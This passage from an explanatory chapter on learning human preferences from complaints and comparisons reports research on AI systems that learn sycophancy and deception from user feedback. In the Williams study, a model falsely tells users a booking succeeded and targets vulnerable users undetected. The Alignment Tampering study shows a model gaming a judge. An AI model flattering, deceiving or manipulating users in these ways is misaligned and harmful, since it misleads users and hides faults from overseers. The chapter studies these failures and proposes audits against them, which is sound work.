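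The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to trust the users' ratings. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April, after two days of monitoring in which user feedback helped to reveal the problem. Earlier user feedback had probably contributed to the flattery. OpenAI has since decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when user tests look good.

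The episode involved both praise and complaints, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed. Its explanation that users sometimes favour agreeable answers fits praise better, although thumbs-downs on less agreeable answers could also make a model more agreeable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined the same danger in controlled experiments. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users in four situations:

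- In therapy conversations, users gave praise when the model supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, users praised agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme views.
- In conversations about a risky decision, users who took the risk had a good experience and rated the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
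- In booking conversations, the booking system failed, and users tended to complain if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

The first three cases mainly involve praise. The booking case most clearly shows the risk of relying on complaints, because the user complained about an honest answer but not about a false one. The user couldn't see that the booking had failed, so the lack of a complaint was not evidence of success.

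Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A random audit might also miss the problem, because a sample of 200 conversations would contain about four with these users and the overall rate of bad cases would look low. Williams and colleagues recommend examining suspicious outputs from the training conversations. Designers could also audit conversations with vulnerable users separately.

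Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the users' ratings to be exploitable, so the experiments show what training on such ratings can produce but not how often real users give them.

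Evidence suggests that real people do reward some of this behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or improve an email with it. They also tested how often each version kept to a correct answer when a user disagreed.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings for respect and satisfaction |
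|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | Significantly lower than the others |
| None | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering version |
| Agree with the user, even against the facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

The final emails were about equally good with every version. The study measured approval rather than spontaneous complaints, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. But a developer who trained on them would have a reason to make the model less accurate under pressure.

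### How complaints and comparisons differ

Complaints take almost no effort to collect, but someone has to experience the bad behaviour first. A comparison can use a recording or a simulation, so it may be a much better choice when a mistake is dangerous, even if it takes more effort to collect.

Complaints can reveal problems that the designer would not have thought to ask about in a comparison. But the designer can ask for comparisons from people who never complain, and about behaviour that the system never shows.

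Comparisons are less noisy than complaints because thresholds, attention and mood affect them less. But someone comparing two paths on a screen may not feel how long the extra 3 seconds are.

**Exposure to gaming.** A system can hide faults from raters as well as users, and raters can also prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Of the participants, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, but those people were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

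Comparisons can also reward a feature that nobody wants. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI", while its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on these rankings raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word higher 79% of the time.

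This is the same problem as the notebook on top of the laptop. Quality and the word "AI" changed together, so the comparisons could not separate them, and when Hahm and colleagues removed the correlation, the effect disappeared. They had built the model to have this flaw, so the result doesn't show how common such correlations are. A designer who uses comparisons can remove a correlation by showing pairs that differ in only one feature, while one who uses complaints would have to change what the system does in real use.

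Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that score a typical situation, and comparisons of such descriptions. Each dataset contained 10,000 items. Other types matched or beat comparisons in many environments, and descriptions generally did best. But comparisons worked relatively well when there were few items. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions were affected least, while rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became considerably less accurate.

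These results weaken the case for using comparisons by default, but they provide little evidence about complaints. The simulated corrections came from expert programs that improved randomly chosen stretches of behaviour, including ones a person might not have bothered to correct. The study included no takeovers or bare complaints.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

If the features have names and each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, combining them is simple:

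P(weights | all feedback) ∝ P(weights) × P(demonstrations | weights) × P(corrections | weights) × P(comparisons | weights)

This assumes that each piece of feedback depends only on the weights, not on the other pieces. A bare complaint or a silent trip just adds another factor.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, apply a similar idea when the features are unknown. They train a neural network to score each demonstration above slightly altered copies of it, each correction above both the robot's original movement and altered copies of the correction, and each preferred path above the one the person rejected. They minimize the sum of the three losses. Scoring a correction above its altered copies assumes the person made the best nearby correction, which is wrong for someone who stops as soon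 as the path is good enough.

The robot can also ask for comparisons. It trains three networks on the same feedback and looks for two paths where each network clearly prefers one, but the networks disagree about which. If they all prefer the same path, the robot estimates that it would learn nothing from asking.

In a simulation with tasks such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of feedback of only one or two kinds. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, the method had lower regret than all three alternatives in one task, and lower regret than two of them in the other two tasks. But the alternatives differed both in the mix of feedback they used and in how they learned from it, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from combining the three kinds.

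Mehta and Losey also compared their network with the update rule for named features, in simulations with 20 pieces of feedback. The update rule did as well or better when the robot knew all the relevant features, but the network usually did better when a feature was missing. A designer with a reliable list of features therefore has little reason to give up the update rule's readable weights for a network.

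People also reveal preferences through their own work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot pass ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person could press a button to approve or reject the robot's action. Their method, PIE, treats a rejection as evidence that one of the other possible actions was better. It also treats each of the person's own actions as a choice that reflects the same weights.

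| Source of feedback | Error in weights, simulated people | Error in weights, 21 real people | Robot's wrong actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

With real people, the overall difference in weight error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the robot made slightly fewer wrong choices when it ignored the buttons. The simulated people pressed a button after every action, while real people did so when they chose. The method also assumes that people want the robot to do a task the way they do it themselves. Someone who carries their own coffee over a laptop may not trust a robot to do the same.

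Combining more types of feedback does not always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from all six types, the result matched the best single type in one running task but was no better than average in a walking task. In an early experiment, corrections were the weakest type, and every pair without them did better than either of its types alone. A designer should therefore test each type separately before combining them.

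### One question about the cup

After the push from A to B and a quiet trip along B, a designer who doesn't know the person's threshold can tell that w exceeds 1 but not whether it exceeds 3.

The robot could now ask the person to choose between B and C. C takes 3 seconds longer but keeps the cup over the laptop for 1 second less. If the person answers B, w is between 1 and 3. If they answer C, w is above 3. Either way, the robot will know the best path on this desk, though not the exact value of w. Asking about A and B would be pointless, since the push already showed that the person prefers B to A.

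Whether the question is worth asking depends on how often the robot will use the answer:

ask if: number of future trips × average loss avoided per trip > cost of asking

Suppose every value of w between 1 and 5 is equally likely after the push. Without an answer, B and C each lose an average of 0.5 seconds per trip compared with the best path. An error-free answer removes this loss, so it takes 8 trips to recover the time spent on a 4-second question. If the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient of 1, the average loss falls only to about 0.22 seconds, and recovering the time takes 15 trips. Mistakes add only a limited loss because they are most common when B and C are almost equally good.

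The designer can make the answer more reliable by enlarging both sides of the tradeoff by the same factor. Asking whether avoiding 5 seconds over the laptop is worth 15 extra seconds also tests whether w exceeds 3. Someone with w = 2 answers the original question wrong 27% of the time, but this one less than 1% of the time. Enlarging the tradeoff works only if the fifth second over the laptop bothers people as much as the first.

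At a new desk, the 9-second detour is worthwhile if w exceeds 2.25. Someone who chose C has a w above 3, so the robot doesn't need to ask them again. For someone who chose B, w could be above or below 2.25, so the robot may need to ask another question.

If several people share the robot, the designer should put the question to a random sample of all of them, including those who never complain. Asking only the person who pushed the arm would make the estimate of that person's w more precise but give no information about anyone else's.

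### Choosing the feedback

| Feedback | Use it when | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints alone | All the remaining weights lead to nearly the same behaviour in the tasks ahead | Keep collecting complaints, and check again when the tasks change |
| Complaints alone | Mistakes are visible, cheap and in both directions, and the audit finds few bad silent cases | Fit the weights and repeat the audit regularly |
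| Complaints and comparisons | The best behaviour in a coming task changes somewhere within the remaining range of weights | Ask people to choose between the two behaviours |
| Complaints and comparisons | The system always errs in one direction, and trying the other would be dangerous | Show the other behaviour in a recording or simulation |
| Complaints and comparisons | Some groups rarely complain | Ask a random sample from each group |
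| Complaints and comparisons | Two features always change together | Show pairs in which only one of them changes |
| Neither is enough | People can't see the fault, as with a failed booking | Check records and outcomes |
| Neither is enough | The harm appears only later | Follow up after enough time has passed |
| Neither is enough | The system can influence what people want or how they rate it | Set limits that ratings cannot change, and have independent experts review its behaviour |
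| Neither is enough | People's reasons involve a feature that the system does not measure | Add the feature, then collect new feedback |
| Neither is enough | People want different tradeoffs but must share one system | Estimate each group's weights, then decide openly how to combine them |
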